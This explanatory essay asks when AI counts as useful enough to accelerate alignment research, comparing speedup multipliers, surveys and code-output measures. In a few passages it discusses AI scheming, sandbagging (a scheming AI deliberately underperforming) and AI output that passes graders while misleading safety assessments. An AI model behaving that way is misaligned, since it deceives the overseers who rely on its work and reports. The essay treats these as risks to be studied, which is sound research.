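# When Is AI Useful Enough to Speed Up Alignment Research? The Competing Definitions

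## What counts as useful, and what a definition must do

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, and of finding out whether they do. One problem it studies is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. This can arise because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. An alignment researcher might write a set of questions that exposes sycophancy, change the training to reduce it, and then check that the improvement holds on other questions. Much of the daily work consists of writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations (tests of how a system behaves) and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails).

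The harder part of alignment research concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Many researchers worry about artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to correct such a system if it pursued the wrong aims. Researchers disagree about what would count as superintelligence and how dangerous a misaligned one would be.

### Why developers want AI to do the work, and why they need a threshold

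Some developers hope that AI will do a large part of alignment research. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) says that automating safety research is the main plan of many AI companies, though he writes in a personal capacity and does not list the companies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, more cautiously describes "a leading proposal" in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take over a growing fraction of alignment research as they become more capable.

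The main argument for the plan is about time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build still more capable ones. In the safety loop, AI systems help people handle powerful AI safely. If the capabilities loop accelerates sharply while alignment work still depends on a few slow human researchers, those researchers will probably not have enough time, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long pause, so he considers it very important to speed up the safety loop.

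One objection is that people want AI's help with alignment because they do not know how to solve it themselves, so an AI that learns from their judgments will repeat their confusions in polished form. Clymer calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes it to the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. He answers that judges can recognise good habits of inquiry, such as updating on evidence and flagging uncertainty, without knowing the right conclusions, and he would test the result by withholding recent research from the AI and seeing how much of it the AI rediscovers. Clymer stresses that this works only if the AI is already making an honest effort at the task.

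Even people who accept the plan need a usefulness threshold to know when it can start. This is the point at which AI counts as useful enough to speed up alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues sketch an example plan that begins with building agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirming that they are not scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Somebody has to decide when the agents "can do" the work. The developer's allocation of staff and computing power depends on that decision, as does what it tells governments and the public about how well its safety research is keeping up.

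If the threshold for usefulness is too low, developers hand over safety research to AIs that do it poorly, and if it is too high, they end up depending on AIs they cannot supervise. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI safely, recommends handing over safety research to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed for it. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to check, and AIs no cleverer than the best human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people. Redwood Research expects the right level to be hard to estimate, even when the time comes to choose it.

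### Three kinds of alignment research

What counts as useful depends on the work. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its quality, and this matters more for automation than the subject of the research.

Carlsmith uses "number-go-up" for work judged by whether a crisp, quantitative metric improved. In alignment, an example is lowering a model's score on a public sycophancy benchmark without making the model worse in other ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents tasks of this kind for ten alignment failures, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The outcome is easy to judge from the score, but a lower score may not mean that the model shows less of the fault in ordinary use.

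Ordinary empirical science has no single score. Reviewers ask whether an experiment is interesting and well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and which new predictions it makes. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this category, because people can reliably check proofs. One such alignment task would be to train a model with a planted hidden aim, give it to a second group of researchers who do not know the aim, and find out which detection methods expose it and why the others fail. Competent reviewers would mostly agree on whether that study was sound, even without a single score for its quality.

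Conceptual research deals with questions that experiments and formal proofs can do little to settle, so people have to judge the arguments by thinking about them. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, fields in which he finds a weaker record of consensus and clear progress. In alignment, a conceptual task might be to decide whether a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to release) still holds for a system more capable than any that researchers have tested. Researchers would not want to check that argument by releasing the system.

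The boundary between conceptual and empirical alignment research moves. For example, the proposal that two AIs should debate each other in front of a human judge began as an argument, and researchers later turned parts of it into experiments. Empirical alignment research, whose results experiments can check, consists of benchmark work and experimental science. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating this research than about automating the conceptual part. He also thinks that success with the empirical part would help with the conceptual part, because automated researchers could run very large numbers of experiments on the methods people use to judge AI's arguments. That is a reason not to dismiss an AI that can only do experiments. But a definition based on benchmark tasks alone measures usefulness only on the kind of research that is easiest to judge.

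### Speeding up the work and handing it over

An imaginary team makes the next distinction easier to see. It has ten alignment researchers, who spend 40% of their hours on coding, 20% on running experiments, 15% on analysis, 15% on ideas and design, and 10% on review and writing. The shares are invented for illustration. If each person works 40 hours, the team's week has 400:

| Activity | Share of hours | Hours per week | What it involves |
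|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 160 | Training scripts, test software, fixing bugs |
| Running experiments | 20% | 80 | Launching jobs, watching them, restarting failures |
| Analysis | 15% | 60 | Reading model outputs, statistics, plots |
| Ideas and design | 15% | 60 | Choosing questions, planning experiments |
| Review and writing | 10% | 40 | Checking colleagues' work, drafting papers |

These activities are part of all three kinds of research. An hour of coding may go toward a benchmark, an experiment on hidden aims, or a tool for testing a theoretical proposal. So a record of how the team spends its hours cannot by itself show which kind of alignment problem the team was working on.

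Suppose the team now gets an AI that writes good code but has no research ideas. It could still help a great deal without matching a human researcher, because coding takes up the largest share of the team's week. A commenter under Clymer's post argued that AIs that are not fully competitive with humans can provide some acceleration, but that humans cannot defer to them. The same commenter guessed that AIs able to do week-long machine-learning tasks on their own, without any interesting new ideas, could plausibly speed up safety work five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough. Another participant agreed with the distinction, comparing such AIs to calculators, but rejected the number. That person argued that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work to yield so large a gain, and that the path to really understanding intelligent systems does not consist of them. Both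 were giving their best guesses, without measurements.

Deference, a much larger step, is Redwood Research's term for having AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks such as rival AI projects, and making the strategic decisions. In full deference, people trust the AIs with everything and have no safeguard that would hold if the AIs were badly misaligned. Both conditions come in degrees. For example, a developer might rely on AI's judgement to interpret experiments while people keep control of strategy. Redwood Research expects such task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference does.

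Full deference requires AIs that are not scheming, reason well in areas where feedback is poor or absent, and do competent, honest work on messy conceptual questions whose answers people cannot easily check. They need not match people in every ability. Redwood Research tentatively thinks, for example, that AIs need not learn new things as efficiently as the best human experts, since they can make up for it with more data and other advantages. But they cannot leave gaps in the work and rely on people to fill them.

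With acceleration, the ten researchers on the example team stay in place and can throw away the AI's bad code or redo a faulty analysis. With full deference, the AI also does the 60 hours of ideas and the 40 hours of review and writing, so the researchers no longer catch its mistakes. Matching top experts, the milestone that Carlsmith takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, does not require full deference, because people could still supervise an AI that did research at that level.

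Many disagreements about whether AI is "useful enough" come from confusing acceleration with deference. The same evidence may show that the coding AI above is useful enough for acceleration but clearly not for deference.

### Five tests for a definition

Developers and researchers have proposed several thresholds for when AI is useful enough, from multipliers of research speed to counts of AI "researchers". Asking the same five questions of each allows a fair comparison. Can anyone measure the threshold now? Is it specific to alignment? Does it compare the work with what would have happened without AI? Does it track results or only activity? Is it hard to inflate?

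A plan needs a threshold that people can locate before they rely on it, and good ideas often fail to provide one. Chen and colleagues concede at the outset that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI, so they turn to alignment failures that public benchmarks already cover. That is a sensible way to make a study feasible, but it also shows why definitions drift towards benchmarks and away from the original question. The example team could start logging its coding hours tomorrow, but it would find it much harder to tell whether its ideas had improved.

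A simple test of whether a definition is specific to alignment is to give the AI to ten engineers who work on making models more capable, instead of to the ten alignment researchers. If the result is the same, the definition is measuring general research or programming ability. Carlsmith notes that capabilities research has plenty of number-go-up work, so an AI that is good at such tasks may well help the engineers more. A general measure still has some value, since alignment researchers write code too, but it cannot show whether safety work is keeping pace with the systems it is supposed to make safe. How far gains in coding carry over to alignment research is an empirical question, and a definition should not assume the answer.

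The test that informal claims most often skip is a comparison with a world without AI. Suppose an AI does 160 hours' worth of coding in a week, writing all of the team's code, and the researchers then spend 70 hours correcting it. The AI has saved 90 hours. Or suppose it runs thirty extra experiments that the team would never have considered worth a person's time. Valuing them at thirty times the cost of a human-run experiment would overstate the gain. The gain is the difference between what ten people achieve with AI and what the same ten would have achieved without it, and nobody can observe both. Clymer's condition for deferring to AI makes this kind of comparison, since it says a developer should defer if the AI process reaches better conclusions than people would otherwise have reached. A definition should take this form, though it is hard to apply to questions that people can't reliably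 answer themselves.

Lines of code, completed experiments and drafted papers measure activity. A result in alignment is something like a training method that reduces deception in cases its inventors did not test, or a finding that leads a developer to change its mind about releasing a model. A well-established negative finding also counts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no AI is scheming, because alignment involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. A research programme that failed in this way would still score highly on any count of its output.

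Measures of an AI's usefulness can be inflated in several ways. A developer that wants to release a product or reassure a regulator has a motive to choose the flattering measure. Researchers may misjudge how much the AI helped them. The AI can also inflate the result, without any plan to deceive, if its training rewarded work that merely looked good to graders. One critic in the discussion under Clymer's post pointed out that the "slop" people fear from AI has subtle faults that make it hard to tell from good work, so it will pass a quick human check. Clymer suggests choosing training tasks on which graders have no strong opinions, so that agreeing with them brings no reward, though he accepts that some bias will remain. Benchmark scores can mislead too, since a model can lower its sycophancy score by contradicting everybody. This is partly why it matters that Chen and colleagues had their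 agents work on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability.

Tests can also understate an AI's ability. Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI might withhold good research that it is able to do, which is known as sandbagging. If there is any reason to suspect an AI of scheming, a poor score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

How strictly to apply the tests depends on what the threshold is for. If the example team overrates a coding assistant, it loses some weeks to bad code and then notices, because people are still running the experiments and reading the results. If it hands its design and review work to an AI it has overrated, the error can pass into the next generation of AI systems before anyone can find it.

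## Speedup multipliers: what is being multiplied

One common usefulness threshold is a speedup multiplier, where AI counts as useful enough once it makes the work go two, three or ten times as fast. The multiplier means little unless the work is specified. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff in an Anthropic survey estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Yet in the same document, which Kwa (2026) quotes, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the overall pace of its progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complains that outsiders could not tell what had increased fourfold. Both figures could be right, since staff can work much faster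 while the models they build improve only a little faster.

### Four quantities that share a name

Task speed compares how long a piece of work takes with and without AI. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated it from 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time staff actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times and cover only tasks on which staff used the agent.

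Engineering speed covers all the work of making software, which in Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (Redwood Research, 2026) includes choosing features, planning how the parts fit together and meeting other engineers. He estimated that at the start of 2026, AI tools were as useful to engineers at the leading companies as working 1.4 times faster. By April, his estimate was about 1.6 for OpenAI and Anthropic. For some tasks, he thought, people needed 3 to 10 times less of their own time. The overall figure is lower partly because other tasks gain much less, and partly because code written with AI tends to be sloppier and its owners understand it less well. These are his best guesses, and he does not argue for them.

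Total research labour adds the rest of what researchers do, such as reading results and deciding what to try next. Greenblatt says AI speeds up a company's labour fourfold if the company would be just as happy to lose its AI tools and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, at the same quality and without tiring. After Anthropic announced Mythos, he guessed, with low confidence, that the true speedup for its staff was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a reason to expect the figure for total labour to be lower. Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic still finds large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

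Research progress is the rate at which new results arrive. It depends on labour and on experiment compute, the computing power used to run experiments. When AI companies talk about overall AI progress, they usually also include the gains from training models on more compute. Greenblatt thought the 1.6-fold engineering speedup made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

### Amdahl's law

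A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, explains much of the gap between task speed and total labour. Suppose a job takes one unit of time without AI. A share p of that time goes to activities that AI makes s times faster, and the remaining 1 − p goes on as before. With AI the first part takes p/s, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

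S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The ten-person example team spends 160 of its 400 weekly hours on coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, those 160 hours shrink to 16. The other 240 hours stay the same, so the team finishes a week's work in 256 hours, a speedup of 1.56. If coding took no time at all, the team would save only 16 more hours a week, and the speedup would be 1.67.

AI speeds up the team more when it helps with more activities. If it also runs experiments and analyses results ten times faster, it speeds up 300 of the 400 hours. Those 300 hours shrink to 30, so the team needs 130 hours in total, a speedup of about 3.1. Even an AI that was three times faster at those activities would double the team's speed, which a tool that only speeds up coding could not do.

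The formula also shows how the team's remaining time is divided. If coding becomes ten times faster, it falls from 40% of the team's time to about 6%, while ideas and design rise from 15% to 23%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this shift at the company. Its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of their effort and become the bottleneck. It warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

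### From labour to progress

Faster researchers can still find themselves waiting for computers. Greenblatt models the pace of AI research and development (AI R&D) as

pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the speedup of labour and C is the growth in experiment compute. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If labour goes four times faster and compute stays the same, the pace rises about 2.15 times. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall AI progress to this kind of research and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. Overall progress then goes about 1.75 times faster.

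He also regards exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour as somewhat plausible. With those values, the same fourfold speedup of labour makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times faster. So even a perfect measurement of the labour speedup would leave the effect on progress uncertain.

For the example team, tenfold faster coding gives four different answers to the question of how much AI speeds things up:

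| Quantity | What the number covers | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed | One piece of coding | 10 |
| Engineering speed | Coding and running experiments (240 hours) | 2.5 |
| Total research labour | All 400 hours | 1.56 |
| Research progress | Results, with the same experiment compute | 1.28 |

The last figure uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, which he chose for research that makes AI more capable. The effect would vary between alignment teams. A group that trains many models to test a method would often wait for compute, while a group working on conceptual questions uses little compute, so a gain in its labour would speed up its research by almost as much. But that group also writes less code, so a coding AI would give it a smaller gain in labour.

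### When people change what they work on

Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps doing the same mix of work, but people do more of the tasks that have become faster. METR (2026) therefore separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time saved on the work people did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value compares the worth of the work done with and without AI. If people divide their time sensibly, uplift in value lies between the other two.

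METR illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code changes. AI doubles the speed of the code changes only. The engineer can now finish the same work in six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer instead keeps working eight hours with the same split, the day produces twice as many code changes. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain is 50%.

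The gap between the bounds widens as the speedup grows. Suppose the example team's output is worth code^0.4 × other work^0.6, so each extra unit of code adds less value than the last. The best division of time then stays the same, and the team still codes for 160 hours but produces ten times as much code. Its uplift on old tasks is 1.56, as before. Its uplift in value is 10^0.4, about 2.5. Without AI, its new week would take 1,840 hours, so its uplift on new tasks is 4.6. A researcher who truthfully says that this week's work would have taken nearly five times as long without AI is describing the uplift on new tasks. Greenblatt thinks such answers from engineers at the leading companies might range from 3 to 20, while he estimates the real gain at 1.6.

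The overstatement can be arbitrarily large. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, consider tasks that people never did before AI and now do often because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps when a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. AI had cut the work from months to minutes, but he had never thought the apps worth months of work, so he gained little. The thirty extra experiments that the example team would never have run by hand are also Cadillac tasks.

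Kwa, who works at METR, estimates uplift from outside using changes in people's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If output is worth code^0.5 × other work^0.5, eight times the code makes researchers √8 ≈ 2.83 times as productive.

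The uplift estimate barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers spend less of their time coding, and only a 23-fold gain per hour could explain the growth in code output. If it substitutes well, they spend most of their day coding, and about a fivefold gain per hour is enough. The implied uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. These figures are close partly by chance, because the dependence happens to disappear when code output has grown about 7.4 times. Strictly fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, cannot explain the data if all the code is equally valuable, because a team that codes half the time could at most double its code output.

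The weak point is whether the code is equally valuable, since AI may write more lines for the same function. Kwa gets 1.84 to 2.08 after making a rough correction for this, based on an earlier METR trial, and allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, though his central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Faster people or more people

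Labour can also grow because the same people work faster (serial uplift) or because more people work at the usual speed (parallel uplift). Greenblatt's choice between AI tools and faster staff measures serial uplift. For parallel uplift, he imagines the company several times larger, with newcomers as skilled as the current staff. The same multiplier speeds up research much less when it comes from parallel uplift. Ten researchers who think twice as fast finish a chain of analyses, each building on the last, in half the time. Twenty researchers at normal speed cannot, because most have to wait for the step before theirs and some repeat each other's work.

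The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a mathematical model of how AI could automate AI research, which assumes that the serial speedup is the square root of the parallel one. The group's median estimate of the parallel coding uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.8, as if companies had 1.8 times as many software engineers and the staff to coordinate them. That makes the serial speedup about 1.34. If the example team's coding goes 1.34 times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.11 for all its labour. Under the same assumption, a tenfold serial speedup would take a hundred times as many people.

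AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the model, gains in coding automation matter less as experiment compute runs short, but better taste can keep research accelerating because it raises the value of each experiment.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa also wrote, cuts the AI Futures model's 33 parameters to eight. Its one variable for automation is f, the share of research tasks AI can do. Kwa assumes that automated tasks are never a bottleneck and that people spend all their time on the rest, so AI multiplies labour by 1/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast AI. He guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which makes the multiplier between 1.33 and 2. His model doesn't treat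 research taste as a separate skill, and its AI never automates everything, whereas in the AI Futures model it eventually can.

Kwa's model and Greenblatt's formula disagree about the role of labour largely because they measure it in different units. Kwa's labour exponent is between roughly 0.1 and 0.35, while Greenblatt's is 0.55, but Kwa counts labour in parallel and Greenblatt counts it serially. If the serial figure is the square root of the parallel one, an exponent of 0.55 on serial labour becomes 0.275 on parallel labour, which is within Kwa's range.

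Any multiplier also involves an assumption about how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, contrasts two accounts. In the additive account, people and AI each do some of the research that alignment needs, and their contributions add up. In the multiplicative account, people increasingly supervise AI as a professor supervises graduate students, and their ability to direct and judge its work limits what they get from it.

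The difference affects what a planner can infer from a speedup figure. An AI that works on its own and produces as much as five researchers makes a team of ten 1.5 times as productive and a single researcher six times as productive, so a multiplier measured on one team is a poor guide to another's. If AI instead multiplies people's understanding, the figure may carry over between teams of different sizes but not between experts and novices. One commenter reported getting value from language models only on questions he could almost answer himself. Another doubted that expertise would limit progress for long and expected a lack of safe ways to oversee stronger AI to limit it more. Neither had measurements. AI could both add output and multiply understanding, with addition closer to the truth for benchmark work that AI can check alone.

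### Two, three, ten or thirty

In August 2026, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project put current coding uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. His target is an "Automated Coder", reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. He places this at an uplift of 20, while the group's full model has a median of 32. Going from 2 to 20 takes a little over four doublings of that excess, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

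This threshold has a rationale, since it marks a decision a company could face. The starting point is less well justified, because the forecaster drew on three sources that measure different quantities: a METR trial that timed tasks, an Anthropic staff poll and Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour. The target also gives little information about the speedup of research as a whole. If 20 is a parallel figure, as coding uplift is in the group's model, the serial figure is about 4.5. Coding 4.5 times faster would speed up the example team's labour by a factor of only 1.45, if its mix of work stayed the same.

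Anthropic's threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration is a sustained doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated that the model did not cross this threshold. How far away the doubling is depends on how much AI must speed up labour to produce it, and estimates differ. Kwa, using Greenblatt's exponents, calculates that labour must go about 3.5 times faster to double the pace of R&D. Greenblatt's own figure is about 5.3, because he includes progress from larger training runs. He thinks the AI Futures model would require around 8. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos card that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would mean about 40 if the starting point was the survey's fourfold gain. Greenblatt finds this hard to believe, unless the survey was measuring a general impression and not labour.

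Requiring that AI cause the doubling also means the threshold is reached later. Kwa works out a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research then goes about 5.1 times faster, and AI's contribution has only just reached two. A doubling is a convenient threshold to report, though no particular danger begins there. Reaching it would mean that models are improving faster, which leaves alignment researchers less time, but it would not show that AI is useful for alignment.

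The figures of 3, 10 and 30 come from an earlier post by Greenblatt, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He wanted labels for levels of ability that did not depend on how scarce compute was, so he multiplied labour rather than progress. He guessed that an AI that speeds labour up three times would seem about as capable as a quite junior engineer, and that one that speeds it up ten times would seem about as capable as a median engineer at a top AI company. For AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work, he suggested the figure might be more than thirty. The numbers stand for these descriptions, which he expected people to disagree about sharply.

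Amdahl's law gives the thresholds a more definite meaning. If AI did part of the work in no time and the rest went on at human speed, the share it had to take over would be 1 − 1/S. The last two columns apply Greenblatt's later formula, with experiment compute held constant:

| Labour speedup | Share of work AI must take over | Pace of AI R&D | Pace of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
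| 3 | 67% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 97% | 6.5 | 4.7 |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than thirtyfold, so the last row is at the edge of its valid range. His earlier post estimated that a tenfold labour speedup would make overall progress about 3.2 times faster, compared with 2.7 here. The earlier figure is higher because that post used a much smaller penalty for scarce compute, which more than offset the smaller role it gave software in progress.

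Even if AI did all the coding, the example team would not double its speed. If AI also ran all the experiments, the speedup would reach 2.5x, so a 3x speedup requires help with analysis as well. Above 4x, AI must do some of the work on ideas and design. At 10x, people do only the 40 hours of review and writing. At 30x, AI does most of that too, and the team has deferred to the AI whether or not anyone decided to. These exact thresholds depend on the invented shares, but any team's speedup is limited by the work it refuses to hand over.

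These definitions can also understate AI's usefulness, because a labour multiplier includes only help with work that employees do or would do. One commenter on Greenblatt's earlier post noted that AI might speed up ordinary tasks less than twofold and still transform research by mass-producing something people never make by hand, such as training environments for other AIs. Greenblatt suggested adding a second condition, that overall AI progress be more than 1.5 times faster for whatever reason. Alignment would need its own condition, since an AI that generated thousands of useful tests for hidden aims might save researchers little time.

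## How speedups are measured, and how far to trust them

A team can't work the same month both with and without AI, so every speedup figure depends partly on an estimate of how much the team would have done in the other case. Researchers make that estimate by asking people, comparing current output with output from before AI, or withholding AI from randomly chosen tasks. None of the figures below separates alignment researchers from other technical staff, so an alignment team's speedup could be higher or lower.

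### Asking people

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. Anthropic says it asked them to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with Mythos Preview. Because the comparison was with no AI at all, the figure does not show how much more staff produced than they would have with earlier models.

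Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases in such estimates or the fine points of the question, and because METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

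Todd is more sceptical in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, partly because he thinks such an informal survey over-represents the heaviest AI users. He also notes that in February, Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of 2x from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. If staff always exaggerated by the same factor, the doubling between the two surveys would still be informative. But Anthropic asked fewer than 20 people about Opus 4.6, so the comparison is weak.

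METR (2026) surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately, which helps clarify what people mean by such answers. The median respondent reported working three times faster, but the medians on three differently worded questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2.

Two of the value questions were how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The first corresponds roughly to serial uplift and the second to parallel uplift. METR expected the number of copies to be larger, since people working in parallel get in each other's way, but the answers showed no clear difference. Respondents may have given the same general impression twice, in which case careful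 wording alone is not enough to measure serial speedup with a survey.

METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It believed a third had agents doing an impressive quantity of productive work, but suspected the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. For the other four, it was either suspicious or had too little information to judge.

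METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about its earlier findings on overestimation and correct for it. They may also overcorrect, or do work that AI helps with less. The last possibility matters for alignment because designing evaluations is a large part of the work of both METR and many alignment researchers. We cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while METR's staff and contacts responded at a much higher rate.

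Greenblatt and METR disagree somewhat about whom to ask. In Redwood Research's post about Mythos, Greenblatt says he would rather hear from employees who understand the different notions of uplift and are interested in forecasting than from an unbiased sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge the value of the work better than the users themselves. An alignment team could ask both groups, provided it published the question. Greenblatt also wants to know how long people spent answering, which would help show whether they calculated a figure like four or gave an impression.

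### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

Much of the gap between speed and value comes from the baseline problem. People's present work includes Cadillac tasks, which they took up only because AI had made them quick. In a 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would have done otherwise, such as interactive dashboards and exploratory work that was not worth doing by hand. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, included a question about output volume, with lines of code and number of documents as examples, so someone who had built ten optional dashboards could truthfully report a large increase.

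Even a little of this work can distort a reported speedup. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, and who gets no help from AI the rest of the week. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic can report a nearly fourfold speedup even if the website adds almost nothing to the research.

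Work that people would have skipped can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had long put off such work, presumably because it was not worth four years of an engineer's time. The value of the fixes to the company is the benefit of having fewer errors, not the four years of labor.

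Estimates made without surveying workers can have the same fault. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time per task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. This gives a gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or 0.17 to 0.18. METR objects that the 80% saving describes only the requests people chose to send to Claude. A secretary may use Claude for the memos it writes well and write the others by hand, though all the memos fall in the same task category. METR argues that if enough people choose their tasks this way, an arbitrarily large speedup on the observed tasks is compatible with an arbitrarily small gain in value.

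As worded, Anthropic's March poll avoids the baseline problem because it concerned projects that staff would have worked on regardless. If they answered it literally, their uplift on old tasks was 4x, and the gain in value would normally be at least that large. But METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may think of the tasks they do now, which would also help explain why Greenblatt's estimate is so much lower, at about 1.55x.

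Records of how people spend their time offer a partial way out. Cunningham (2025) points out that if a researcher knows the share of time people gave to a task both before and after AI, the change reveals how easily that task substitutes for other work. Take the ten-person example team, which spent 40% of its time on coding, and suppose that AI makes coding ten times faster. Under the same kind of model that Kwa uses, the gain depends on what happens to the 40%:

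| Share of time on coding after AI | Gain in the value of the team's work |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 3.2 |

The team would gain more if extra code could easily replace other work, because it would shift time towards coding, and less if the code were only useful alongside human analysis, because it would shift time towards analysis. The calculation assumes that people divide their time sensibly and that the ease of substitution stays constant. Cunningham warns that the second assumption is riskier when the time savings are large. The calculation also needs a log from before AI, which a team that has already adopted the tools cannot create.

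### Counting output

Counting output doesn't require anyone to imagine how they would have worked without AI. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, and said that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. It adds that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding.

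Kwa based his correction for wordier AI code on METR's 2025 trial, in which ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. At Anthropic, output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and then eight times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of this increase, because AI already wrote most of the code when it began and, he says, newer models are not much wordier. His argument is reasonable, but his evidence about wordiness is anecdotal, and he concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it get longer.

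Some of the new code does what its author wanted without advancing the research much. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He suggests a minimum value for such work. Most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so work that would have taken an hour before AI still takes them at least 2.4 minutes. If they choose it sensibly, it must be worth at least 2.4 minutes of ordinary coding. This minimum is very low, and it assumes that people don't choose the work because using AI is fun, which Kwa thinks they sometimes do.

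Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average per person could also have risen because occasional contributors stopped, without anybody working faster. Kwa considers this unlikely.

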